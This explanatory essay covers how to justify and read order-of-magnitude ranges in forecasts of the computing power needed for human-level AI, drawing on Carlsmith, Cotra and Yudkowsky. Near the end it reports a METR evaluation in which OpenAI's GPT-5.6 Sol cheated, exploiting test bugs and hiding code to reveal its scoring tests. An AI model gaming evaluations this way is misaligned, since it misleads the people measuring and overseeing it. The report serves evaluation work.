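# Order-of-Magnitude Ranges in Technology Forecasts: How to Justify Them and How to Check Their Source

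## What a thousandfold range says and what it leaves out

Forecasters often have to estimate quantities nobody has measured, such as the cost of a machine that does not yet exist. When the evidence is thin, they tend to give a range, sometimes a very wide one. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a range whose top is a thousand times its bottom spans three orders of magnitude.

One range of this width puts the computing power needed to run human-level AI (roughly, a system that can do the intellectual work a person can do) at 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, writes FLOP for operations and FLOP/s for operations per second. The T stands for tera, or 10^12, so the range runs from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

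### The range beside current hardware

Readers can compare those endpoints with real machines, whoever first chose them. The Rubin GPU is a current AI chip from NVIDIA. Its platform's first quarter of production shipments ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, entered the ranking of the world's fastest machines in first place in June, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and was still first in the list that TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November.

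| Hardware | Kind of speed | FLOP/s | Against 10^14 to 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | Peak, 64-bit numbers (FP64) | 3.3 × 10^13 | A third of the bottom |
| One Rubin GPU | Peak, 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 4 × 10^15 | 40 times the bottom, 1/25 of the top |
| One Rubin GPU | Peak, 4-bit numbers (NVFP4, sparse) | 5 × 10^16 | Half the top |
| LineShine | Achieved, HPCG benchmark | 2.2 × 10^16 | About a fifth of the top |
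| LineShine | Achieved, HPL benchmark, 64-bit | 2.2 × 10^18 | 22 times the top |

NVIDIA's figures for the same chip differ by a factor of about 1,500. Most of the difference comes from number format, because a chip can do far more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long, precise ones. The "sparse" figure also counts operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. The choice of format can therefore change a chip's rating by more than the whole forecast range, and a claim in "TFLOP/s" that omits the format is ambiguous by about as much as its stated uncertainty. For AI work, the 16-bit figure is a reasonable default. On that basis, a human-level system would need somewhere between a fortieth of a Rubin chip and 25 Rubin chips.

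Those are peak speeds, which hardware doesn't reach in practice. The usual correction is utilization, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, defines as the speed of the model's own computation divided by the hardware's peak speed. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady-state pretraining on NVIDIA's older B300 chip, or about 470 TFLOP/s out of a peak of 2,250, and 18% when the average includes the slow start after each interruption. A Rubin chip at 21–50% of its 16-bit peak would deliver roughly 0.8 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, though utilization may well be different when running a finished system than when training one.

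Supercomputers show the same gap, and its size depends on the task. LineShine has a theoretical peak of 2.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and achieves 80% of it on HPL, a benchmark made of dense arithmetic. On HPCG, which resembles data-heavy applications more closely, it achieves less than 1%. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* reports that El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, achieved 1.809 × 10^18 on HPL against a claimed capability of 2.821 × 10^18. The fastest computer in the world therefore reaches about 22 times the top of the range on HPL but falls short of it on HPCG.

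### Running a system is not training it

The claim is about the computing speed a finished system uses while it runs. Training, the process that produces the system, is measured in a different unit, as a total amount of computation.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* estimates that, for each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter when it runs and about 6 during training, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the active ones are those used to process a given token. Training takes about three times as much computation per token because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter.

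A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token to run, so at 50 tokens a second it needs 10^13 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of the range. Training it on 10 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The speed needed for training depends on the deadline. A machine that sustained 10^17 FLOP/s would finish in just under two years, and a machine at 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 1,900 years.

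It is easy to confuse a total amount of computation with a speed when both are written as bare powers of ten. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to use more than 10^26 FLOP in training. A machine at the top of the range, running at 10^17 FLOP per second, would take a billion seconds, or 32 years, to do that much computation. The training total therefore doesn't exceed the range by a factor of a billion, and it doesn't directly show how much speed Grok-3 needs in order to run.

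"Needs to run" also implies a minimum speed. A computer a thousand times too slow could still run the system if it had enough memory, but it would take about 17 minutes to do each second's worth of work. "Needs" presumably means "needs in order to work at about a human pace", but readers have to infer this.

### Orders of magnitude and logarithmic scales

On a one-metre ruler marked evenly from 0 to 100,000 TFLOP/s, the bottom of the range, 100 TFLOP/s, is one millimetre from the left end. The mark for 1,000 is at one centimetre and the mark for 10,000 is at ten centimetres, so the last order of magnitude, from 10,000 to 100,000, takes up nine tenths of the ruler. A logarithmic scale gives equal lengths to equal ratios, so each of the three orders of magnitude takes up a third of the range.

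The middle of the range depends on the scale. On a linear scale it is 50,050 TFLOP/s. On a logarithmic scale it is 10^15.5 FLOP/s, or about 3,160 TFLOP/s, which is sixteen times lower and close to the 16-bit peak of one Rubin chip. For a quantity this uncertain, the logarithmic middle usually makes more sense, because forecasters tend to be wrong by a factor (such as "ten times too high") rather than by a fixed amount. But using a logarithmic scale to draw the range does not imply that each order of magnitude is equally probable, which is a further assumption about what the forecaster believes.

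### Subjective probability, coverage and calibration

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 thinks rain is more likely than not but would not be astonished by a dry day. People can also express beliefs about a quantity by spreading probability over its possible values. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) described a web application in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that asked users to do this for several unknowns, including the amount of computation required to model the brain. A user who thought one value "most likely" still had to enter how likely. Part of their motive was that AI forecasts rarely came in this form. They noted that Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book gave ranges for its predictions but no probabilities.

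The probability that matters most for a range is its coverage, which is how likely the forecaster thinks it is that the true value lies inside. The same endpoints can mean very different things depending on the coverage. If a forecaster gives 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s a coverage of 50%, she thinks the true value is as likely to be outside the range as inside it. At 95%, she allows a one in twenty chance that it is outside. A reader who assumes 95% when the forecaster meant 50% underestimates the risk of a value outside the range by a factor of ten.

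A forecaster is well calibrated if her ranges contain the true values as often as she says they will. If she gives 80% ranges for twenty quantities and sixteen of them contain the true values, her record matches her stated coverage. If only ten do, she has been drawing her ranges too narrow. A single range can't show whether she is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses with one 80% range in five.

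There may also never be a clear test of the range in the running example. In a report on brain computation for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, a researcher remarks that it seems easier in general to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is strictly required. If engineers run a human-level system at 10^16 FLOP/s, they will have shown only that the requirement is no higher than that. A more efficient program might still need only 10^14, or even 10^13, which would put the true requirement outside the range.

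### Four meanings of the same two endpoints

A missing coverage figure would be a small defect if every range expressed somebody's belief. Many do not.

Some ranges are statistical intervals, which a procedure computes from data. For example, Epoch AI compared two estimates of how fast training computation has grown and reported a 90% confidence interval of −0.4 to 0.7 for the difference between the slopes. It used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing data, redoes the calculation on each, and measures how much the answer varies. The interval contains zero, so Epoch found no statistically significant difference. The 90% means that if the procedure's assumptions hold, about nine in ten intervals it produces would contain the true value. Anyone with the same data and method should get nearly the same endpoints. Computing such an interval for the running example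 would require a sample of human-level systems with measured speeds. The example's endpoints also don't look computed, because calculations seldom return two exact powers of ten.

A subjective interval is a person's judgment from evidence that does not settle the matter. The Coefficient Giving report gets its range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s from the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's biological mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, a summary of the report, says that such numbers are best guesses from inconclusive evidence and that there are reasons for pessimism about their robustness. Two careful people could read the same neuroscience and give different endpoints without either making an arithmetic mistake.

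A range can also show the spread of published estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s for the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities. Only the lowest and highest estimates set this range, so a new estimate can widen it but never narrow it. AI Impacts adds that it has not reviewed the older estimates it lists and that some do not look credible even on the surface, so the range should not be read as AI Impacts' own uncertainty. It is even less a sign of agreement, yet *Structural estimates of human computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a span of 10^13 to 10^28 the "academic consensus".

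Finally, the endpoints may come from different assumptions. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, or simulate it closely enough to reproduce its workings. AI Impacts gives the pair's figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 if the simulation must include the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 if it must include their metabolism. The range "10^18 to 10^25" is accurate but misleading, because it includes values such as 10^20 that none of these levels of detail gives. Someone unsure which level is necessary should expect the truth to be near one of the three figures, with comparatively little probability in the gaps.

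All of the following invented sentences shorten to "human-level AI needs 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s":

- "In our sample of human-level systems, the 90% confidence interval for the average running speed is 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s."
- "I think it 80% likely that the requirement lies between 100 and 100,000 TFLOP/s."
- "The lowest published estimate is 100 TFLOP/s and the highest is 100,000."
- "If a simple model of the neuron is enough, the requirement is 100 TFLOP/s; if the chemistry matters, it is 100,000."

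A reader who has only the short version cannot work out the long one, which matters when a new estimate appears or when someone needs a single number to plan around. If a new paper argues for 1,000,000 TFLOP/s, the spread of published estimates must widen tenfold, but a forecaster who finds the paper unconvincing can leave her subjective interval unchanged. A planner might choose 3,000 TFLOP/s because it is near the logarithmic middle of the range. That may be a fair central guess if the range is a subjective interval, but neither of the two assumptions about neurons supports it.

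### What a complete statement contains

Five items are enough to prevent most of these misreadings.

1. The quantity. "Computing power for human-level AI" could mean the least that would suffice or the amount that the earliest system will use. It could also mean the cost of emulating a brain, which is a different thing from matching its abilities: even the lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's three figures is ten times the top of the running example, while Eric Drexler, who compared narrow AI systems with the brain functions they resemble, concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.
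2. The unit. For computing speed this includes the number format and whether the speed is peak or achieved. It also includes any conversion. AI Impacts obtained one brain estimate, 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, from a measure of how fast a computer passes messages through a network, on the premise that brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic. It says that it has not investigated how similar the ratios are.
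3. The coverage, as a percentage. If the range is a spread of estimates or a pair of assumptions it has no coverage, and the statement should name what it is instead.
4. The date of the judgement, which may be much older than the page that carries it. AI Impacts, for example, says that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.
5. The source, or the person whose judgement it is. For a spread this means the authors of the extreme estimates as well as whoever collected them.

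With invented details, the running example might then read: "In November 2026 Jane Smith judged it 80% likely that the lowest achieved speed, in 16-bit arithmetic, at which one copy of a human-level AI system could work at a human pace is between 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s." This is clumsier than "100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s", but it is specific enough to disagree with. It would be better still if Smith added how she divides the other 20% between values below and above the range, since a requirement below 10^14 would mean that a single current chip is more than enough.

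## Building the range from factors and rival methods

Hardly anyone can guess directly how fast a computer must be to run human-level AI, but neuroscientists know roughly how many connections a brain has and how often its cells fire. Forecasters therefore tend to build a very wide range out of narrower ones. They define the quantity, split it into factors that multiply together, give each factor a range, and combine the ranges. They then estimate the same quantity by another method, preferably with different inputs, and try to explain the gap if the two results differ.

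The definition comes first because it determines which factors to multiply. A forecaster estimating the computing speed enough to reproduce the signalling between brain cells needs factors that describe those cells. If she is estimating the speed of the first human-level system built, she also needs a factor for how inefficient its engineers' design will be, and the range for that factor may be wider than any of the others.

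### Multiplying ranges

Suppose she chooses the signalling definition and settles on three factors, with these invented numbers:

| Factor | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Signals per connection per second | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP to model one signal | 1 | 10 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^14 | 10^17 |

The product runs from 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s, which is the running example.

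Suppose also that she gives each factor's range a coverage of 90%, with a 5% chance of a value below it and a 5% chance of a value above. The coverage of the product's range can be higher than 90%, because the factors may be independent, meaning that learning the true value of one would not change her view of the others. If they are, the chance that all three exceed their high ends is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. A high value of one factor will usually be combined with a middling or low value of another, and the product will land well inside the thousandfold range.

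Logarithms make the correct range easy to find, because they turn multiplication into addition. The calculation assumes that the factors are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. A tenfold 90% range extends half an order of magnitude either side of its middle, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so each factor has a standard deviation of 0.5/1.645 = 0.304 orders. Because the factors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, and the product of the three has a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.304²) = 0.527 orders. Its 90% range extends 1.645 × 0.527 = 0.866 orders on each side, so the whole range is 1.73 orders wide, a factor of about 54.

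A shortcut is to add the widths themselves in quadrature: √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3 = 1.73. Around the logarithmic middle of 10^15.5 FLOP/s, this gives a 90% range of about 430 to 23,000 TFLOP/s. She can still report 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s, but under these assumptions that range has about 99.6% coverage. The choice of a bell curve has only a modest effect. If she instead spread each factor's probability evenly along a logarithmic scale, the 90% range would be about 70-fold rather than 54-fold.

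The width of the range depends heavily on whether the factors are independent. If the logarithms of every pair of factors have a correlation of ρ, the width becomes √(3 + 6ρ) orders of magnitude.

| Relation between the three factors | Width of the 90% range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1.73 orders | 54 |
| Partly correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 2.45 orders | about 280 |
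| Fully correlated (ρ = 1) | 3 orders | 1,000 |

A forecaster who multiplies the endpoints and still reports 90% has to argue that her factors rise and fall together, usually by pointing to a common cause. For example, if the fine timing of signals matters to thought, a model of the brain needs more updates per second and probably more arithmetic per update. A forecaster who reports the 54-fold range has to argue that no such cause links the factors and that she hasn't left one out. This is hard because the same person chose all three ranges and may have erred in the same direction each time. Factors can also offset one another. If neurons fire more often than she thought, each signal may well involve less computation, in which case even 54-fold is too wide.

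Independent factors can produce a thousandfold 90% range, but only if their individual ranges are wide enough or there are enough of them. Three factors with 54-fold ranges would do it, and so would nine with tenfold ranges.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), is probably the fullest attempt at the whole procedure. Carlsmith looked for processing speeds that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He trained in philosophy rather than neuroscience, and consulted more than 30 experts. He assumed enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processor busy, which a real machine might lack.

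Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and he thinks it most plausible that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike (an electrical pulse) that arrives at a synapse. About 1 FLOP covers simple models of how the spike affects the next neuron, and the rest of the range allows for complications. Multiplying the low ends gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10^17 FLOP/s.

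Those totals work out to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. The higher figure would be enough to run a version of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe a neuron's electrical behaviour in more detail than he expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary. He thinks the same amount of computation plausibly covers learning, and doubts that the brain's other signalling mechanisms add much, because they tend to be slower, less precise or rarer.

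Carlsmith multiplied the low ends of the three factors' ranges together, then the high ends, and his summary doesn't give the ranges' coverage. If each range had 90% coverage and the factors were independent, the combined width would be √(1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.45 orders of magnitude instead of 4, or roughly 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The number of FLOPs per spike contributes most to this width. Knowing the number of synapses exactly would narrow the range only from 2.45 orders to 2.24, whereas knowing the FLOPs per spike exactly would narrow it to 1.41.

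The wider range may still be better, because the three factors leave things out. Carlsmith mentions a neural-network model of a single neuron that needs so much compute that it could suggest 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. He finds the reasons for smaller compute budgets more convincing than those for larger ones.

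His other three methods start from different facts. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to calculate how many operations an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts. The communication method estimates computing speed from how fast the brain moves information.

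| Method | Starting point | Whole-brain estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Retina, from Hans Moravec's estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 (calculations per second) |
| Functional | Retina, from neural-network models | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Visual cortex, from image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy cost of erasing bits | Ceiling of 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
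| Communication | Comparison with a V100, an older NVIDIA chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Speed of passing messages through a network | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The estimates based on the retina differ the most. Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Estimates based on networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells are 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith can explain part of the gap, since the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion, and the networks may do more arithmetic than the job requires. Scaling up to the brain adds three more orders of magnitude of uncertainty, because the multiplier ranges from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

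The visual cortex range is different because it is closer to a set of scenarios than to an interval. An efficient image classifier that processes ten images a second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes that matching human performance would take 10 to 1,000 times as much, and that the task occupies between 0.003% and 1% of the brain's capacity. He calls the inputs "very made-up". His low figure combines the smallest multiplier with the largest share of the brain, and his high figure combines the largest multiplier with the smallest share.

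The communication method shows why a forecaster should check that her methods are independent. AI Impacts, whose estimate Carlsmith repeats without vouching for it, counted each spike through a synapse as one message and got 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 messages a second. Carlsmith uses nearly the same count in the mechanistic method. AI Impacts then multiplied by 500 to 600 FLOP/s per message, the ratio it found in eight supercomputers, while Carlsmith multiplied by 1 to 100. The communication method gives a higher answer almost entirely because of this larger multiplier. The overlap between the two ranges is hardly evidence that the spike count is right, because an error in the firing rate would move both.

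A forecaster could average several methods and report a narrower range if their errors were independent. Carlsmith instead treats the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low, and the retina networks as even weaker evidence that it is. The ceiling from the limit method is less certain than it looks, because a brain need not erase bits as a computer does when it performs a FLOP, but he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed that ceiling. These judgements are sensible but hard for anyone else to reproduce. He also warns that his choice of experts plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures, so their support for the mechanistic range is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests.

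### Enough and required

Carlsmith's overall conclusion gives two subjective probabilities. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer with the right software to match the brain's performance, and he gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. Together, these imply a less than 50% chance that the minimum is above 10^15, including the less than 10% chance that it is above 10^21, but they don't set a lower bound.

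The two statements also don't determine how likely the mechanistic range is to contain the true requirement, since they are consistent with almost no probability above 10^17 or with more than 40%. Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 would be enough, but a reader who restates this as "90% likely to lie between 10^13 and 10^17" has added the 90% herself. Carlsmith does give more specific probabilities in an appendix, with a median near 10^15, but they are for one type of brain model and not for the minimum that would suffice.

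He uses a bridge to explain the difference between an amount that is enough and one that is required. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river, and the only example you know is an old one made of 100,000 bricks. You can be confident that 100,000 is enough, but you don't know whether a better design would need only 20,000. One working design shows that an amount is enough, but to show that it is required you must rule out every design that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Because the brain is one working design, evidence about it can lower the upper end of a range but does very little to show that the lower end shouldn't be lower still.

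In the running example, the two endpoints therefore deserve different amounts of trust. A brain-based argument for 100,000 TFLOP/s as the top is an ordinary empirical argument that could be right or wrong, but one for 100 TFLOP/s as the bottom also has to assume that engineers won't find a much more efficient way to do what brains do.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra wanted his numbers as an input. She was estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact large enough to transform the economy. In a draft that she made public for comment, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took about 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and added one order of magnitude to allow for the limits of current designs. She then used this formula:

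Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's speed in FLOP per second of its own experience. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α around 0.8. H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is the length of experience each example takes up. The horizon is short if the model can learn from predicting the next word and long if it must act for months before anyone can tell how well it did.

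Cotra assumed that a model with ten times the speed also has ten times the parameters, so F and P are not independent, and F in effect enters the product twice. With α at 0.8, an error of one order in F becomes an error of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 orders in training computation, which she rounds to about two. If F had the thousandfold range of the running example, that range alone would make the training requirement span 5.4 orders, a factor of about 250,000. If F and P were independent and each had that range, combining them in quadrature would give 3.8 orders, a factor of about 7,000.

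H was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and divided this range into short, medium and long horizons with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. She added three hypotheses based on other biological facts. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up, which comes to 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years). The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our ancestry, which comes to 10^41 FLOP (10^21 creatures alive at a time, each performing about 10^4 FLOP/s, for 10^16 seconds). The genome anchor keeps a brain-like speed and a long horizon but uses the 750 million bytes in the human genome to set the number of parameters.

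| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | None given | 10% |

Cotra combined these hypotheses as a weighted mixture instead of multiplying them like factors, because they are competing answers to one question. Each contributes its own spread of values in proportion to its probability. The medians alone cover 13 orders of magnitude. Starting from the raw lifetime figure puts the bottom of the spread around 10^24 FLOP, but there is no natural top, because the 10% of probability beyond the anchors has no location. Cotra plots that 10% as a "dummy distribution" whose position she calls completely irrelevant. Any upper endpoint, such as 10^50 FLOP, is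 therefore a decision about where to cut off the tail.

She also used evidence from outside biology. AlphaStar, a system that plays the computer game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. If that much were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. She therefore set the probability below 10^23 to roughly zero and reduced it on a sliding scale up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon one. This is a good way to trim a range because she states why she excludes the low values, and a reader who doubts that a company would have noticed the opportunity can restore them. She gave less support for other choices, such as placing the lifetime median three orders of magnitude above its anchor, which she did "somewhat arbitrarily".

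### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, thinks this whole approach estimates the wrong thing. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters who used the brain, or evolution, to estimate what AI needs. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use computation.

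He claims that the computing power needed for AI depends on how much its builders know. A civilisation with a deep understanding of intelligence could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain, partly because chips can do long chains of steps much faster than neurons can. One with a poor understanding might need far more. When AI arrives then depends on the supply of computing power, the growth of knowledge, and the computing power required at each level of knowledge. People can graph the first but not the second, and he says we know almost nothing about the third.

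He doesn't think wide intervals help either. If an estimate concerns the wrong quantity, using five methods with generous margins still produces an estimate of the wrong quantity, though a wide enough range may contain the truth by luck. He has a point, whatever one thinks of brains, because quadrature and mixtures deal with uncertainty within a model and can't make an irrelevant model relevant.

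Comparisons between evolved and engineered things may be less arbitrary than the 20-watt example suggests. Cotra cites a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to the funder, who found that human-made devices tend to do 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy consumption than their natural counterparts. A forecaster who needs a range three orders of magnitude wide can get some information from a comparison that is usually off by one to three orders in a known direction, but it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for computation.

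Defenders also say that Cotra meant the anchors to describe compute-heavy routes to AI that might work, not to predict how engineers will build it. By the time someone can afford the compute for one of these routes, someone may well have found that route or one that needs less compute. Read this way, the estimate is a soft upper bound. Cotra's wording fits this reading, since she gives about an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis, or one requiring less compute, would work with 2020 methods. The reading is also consistent with one of Yudkowsky's complaints, that estimates based on a wasteful method are predictably too high, since an upper bound is expected to exceed the true value.

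The remaining disagreement is over whether the compute-intensive route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that the language models of 2020, if scaled up, would stall not very far beyond the level they had already reached. If so, the anchors would not even be upper bounds. This objection is strong against anyone who treats brain figures as a requirement or a central estimate, but much weaker against someone who claims only that a certain amount of compute would probably be enough.

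### Cotra's revisions, and the factor without a range

Cotra's model originally gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*. Two years after the draft, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had loosened her definition of transformative AI and seen faster progress than she expected. She had also become more optimistic about short-horizon training, which changed her view of H, the factor she had been least sure of.

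In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that its largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200%. With this and smaller errors, her assumptions implied that effective computation (hardware adjusted for how efficiently people use it) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 230.

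Cotra based the algorithm figure mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and she said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised her for modelling core variables like this one as single values when they should have been distributions. The strange anchors attracted a lot of argument but mattered much less, because, according to Alexander, the high and low ones roughly cancel and a model that keeps only the central one gives nearly the same dates. A forecaster can give one input a range of thirteen orders of magnitude and still be overconfident because she entered another as a constant.

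Alexander says Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s, but that the new paradigm he expected had not appeared by 2026 and the trends Cotra relied on had mostly held. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, he got 2030. That date agrees with much current opinion, which is weaker support than agreement with an actual event would be.

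Alexander also thinks progress has ruled out the shortest horizons, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. This seems to confuse the time a task takes people with Cotra's H, which is the length of a training example. If a system learned mostly from short examples and can now do such tasks, that is a reason to think training on short examples can achieve more than she assumed.

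### A wide interval that came from data

In June 2026, a measurement of how long a task an AI system can manage produced an interval nearly as wide as the running example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval runs from less than two working days to about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

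The cause was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and had to decide how to count it.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
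|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly doesn't. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks. The remaining shorter tasks could still show that the horizon was not very short, so the bottom of the interval is fairly firm, but little data remained to limit the top. The interval is therefore lopsided, with the estimate of 71 hours five and a half times the bottom and the top 160 times the estimate.

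Even this interval omits some of the uncertainty, because it takes the scoring rule as given. Changing the rule moves the estimate from 11.3 hours to over 270, far outside the 5 to 40 hours that METR computed under its standard rule. The discarded runs are also not a random sample, because discarding them removed some tasks entirely and left others intact. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and that 270 hours is well beyond the lengths its tasks can measure reliably. It does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the situation to a bathroom scale that one should question because it shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

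METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

More long tasks, with fewer loopholes, would narrow METR's interval. Carlsmith's widest factor, the computation needed to model a spike, is harder to narrow because neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally.

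## Setting the width by judgement and testing it

When nobody can measure a factor, as with the FLOPs needed to model a spike, the forecaster has to choose its range. The choice is less arbitrary if she asks herself, or an expert, questions with definite answers, such as "What value does the truth have only a 5% chance of falling below?" The answer is the 5th percentile, which together with the 95th makes a 90% range. "How uncertain are you?" is too vague, because the answer has no units and can't be wrong.

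### Asking for the ends of a range

The usual advice is to ask for the two ends of the range before the middle, because people tend to stay too close to the first number they have in mind, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. A forecaster who begins with a best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s may also stay too close to it, even though her number isn't arbitrary.

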